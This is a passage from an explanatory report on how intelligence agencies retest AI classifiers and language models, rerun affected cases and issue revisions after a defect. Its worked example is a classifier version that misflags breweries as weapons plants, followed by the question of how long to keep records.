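Products that rely on the absence of a flag also need a link to the model. An assessment that a province has no suspected weapons plants may depend entirely on a classifier that flagged nothing there. If the classifier turns out to miss plants, a search for products that cite its flags will not find that assessment.

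### When to test again

An agency can't repeat a 1,000-site trial every week, so it should decide in advance which events require a new test:

- The vendor announces a new version, or changes the threshold, the standing instructions or the way it processes images.
- A routine check gives a different result. For a classifier, the agency can submit the same 20 images every week and compare the scores, which should normally be identical.
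- Analysts start using the model on a new region, language or type of sensor.
- Another customer reports a defect.
- Several confirmed mistakes have something in common.

Most of the classifier's flags are wrong even when it works as expected, so a single wrong flag does not justify testing it. But if inspectors visit three flagged sites and all three are breweries, the agency has a reason to test the classifier on breweries.

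Routine checks also miss some faults. The bug in Anthropic's tool affected only sessions left idle, so a check that opened a new session each morning would not have detected it.

### Rerunning the affected cases

Once the agency suspects a defect, it should rerun the saved inputs on the old version, if it still can, and then on the new one. A different answer from the new version does not show that the old answer was wrong. Even the same version can give different answers to the same question. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that this happened 2.8 percent of the time in one set of repeated questions and 7.0 percent in another. At the higher rate, about 7 of 100 answers would change even if the model stayed the same, so 9 changed answers out of 100 would be unremarkable, but 30 would be strong evidence that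 something was different.

The new version may also have its own faults. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found tasks on which newer Claude models did worse than their predecessors. It also reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The researchers suspected a silent change to the system, though one repetition can't rule out ordinary variation.

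The agency therefore needs to test the model versions on cases with known answers to learn which is more often right about the kind of site in question. It also needs reruns to find out which published statements would change.

### A defect in 40 products

Suppose the agency tests version 3.2 of the vendor's classifier on 200 breweries after three wrong flags on breweries, and it flags 60 of them, or 30 percent. The original trial found a false-positive rate of 2 percent, but few of its 1,000 innocent sites were breweries. With a detection rate of 90 percent, a flag on a site that looks like a brewery has a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 45. If weapons plants are as rare among such sites as among the vendor's 5,000 sites, the chance that the flag is right falls from about 8 percent to about 0.6 percent.

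According to the agency's records, 40 products used this version's flags on such sites. The vendor supplies version 3.3, which flags only 6 of the 200 breweries and still finds 9 of the 10 former weapons plants, and the agency reruns the saved images through it.

| What the flag did | Products | Result of the review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried a main judgment | 6 | Other evidence still supports 2; 3 lose their support; 1 cannot be checked because nobody saved the image | 2 substantive revisions, 4 substantive recalls |
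| Supported a lesser point | 21 | The flag remains in 12 and disappears in 9 | 21 substantive revisions |
| Led the analyst to other evidence | 13 | The judgment rests on material that the analyst read | No notice, but a note in the file |

The 12 products that keep the flag need an annotation with the new error rates, because the old descriptor understated how often the classifier labels a brewery as a weapons plant. The agency removes the claim from the other 9 products and reissues them. Both kinds of notice should be titled "substantive revision," since ODNI no longer allows "reissue" or "correction" in the title.

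The agency should begin with the six products whose main judgments depended on a flag, and should warn their readers before the reruns finish. Waiting for certainty would leave doubtful judgments in circulation, as it did with Curveball's reports. None of ODNI's five labels means "under review," so the closest option is a substantive revision that adds a warning.

The agency recalls the unchecked product because its main judgment rests on a classifier with a known defect, and the agency cannot check whether the defect affected that judgment. The flag could still be correct. If new imagery supports the judgment, the agency can publish it again with better evidence.

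ODNI requires a separate notice for each product, so the defect requires 27 notices. Each should identify the defect in the same words so that a reader who receives several can see that they have one cause. The agency must also look for later products that cite the four it recalled, and other agencies must do the same. Someone has to remove the recalled products from the collections that language models search, or a model like the one behind Output B could repeat the withdrawn judgments to an analyst who never received a notice.

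### Records that expire before the judgment does

The example depends on saved images and settings, but ODNI's rule for changeable sources may let an agency discard them after a year. ODNI requires agencies to keep the finished product, including its sourcing information, as a document of record, so the endnote can remain on file after the output it describes has been discarded.

Corrections can come years after publication. In February 2026 the CIA retracted or substantially revised 19 products from the previous decade because, it said, they fell short of analytic standards and were not independent of political considerations. The oldest of the three it released dated from January 2015 (CIA, 2026). An agency that kept changeable sources for only a year would have discarded that product's sources about ten years before the correction.

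Critics disputed those retractions, which did not concern AI. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that the recommendation had come from political appointees. Joey Stabile of American University argued in Lawfare that one of the withdrawn assessments contained strong analysis. To settle such a dispute about a model-based product, a reviewer needs the original output and the test results.

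An agency has reasons not to keep every record. A spy who obtained a complete archive of prompts would learn what worries the agency, and privacy law may limit how long the agency can hold some data. A sensible compromise is to keep records longest for outputs that supported a main judgment.

Even a perfect archive doesn't preserve the model, so once a vendor withdraws version 3.2, the agency can no longer test it on breweries, cover part of an image to see whether the score changes, or compare its mistakes with those of a second classifier. The agency can still look up the sites it now knows to be breweries and count the false flags, but only if it saved the scores for all 5,000 sites and not just the score for Output A. Output B also depends on a report collection that changes every day, so rerunning the old question on the old model would not reproduce the original conditions without a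 copy of the collection as it stood then.

A contract can require the vendor to give notice before it retires a version and to leave a working copy in a secure government facility. If the vendor agrees only to give notice, the agency can use the notice period to run the old version on every known site it has, including types that nobody yet suspects of causing errors, and keep all the scores.
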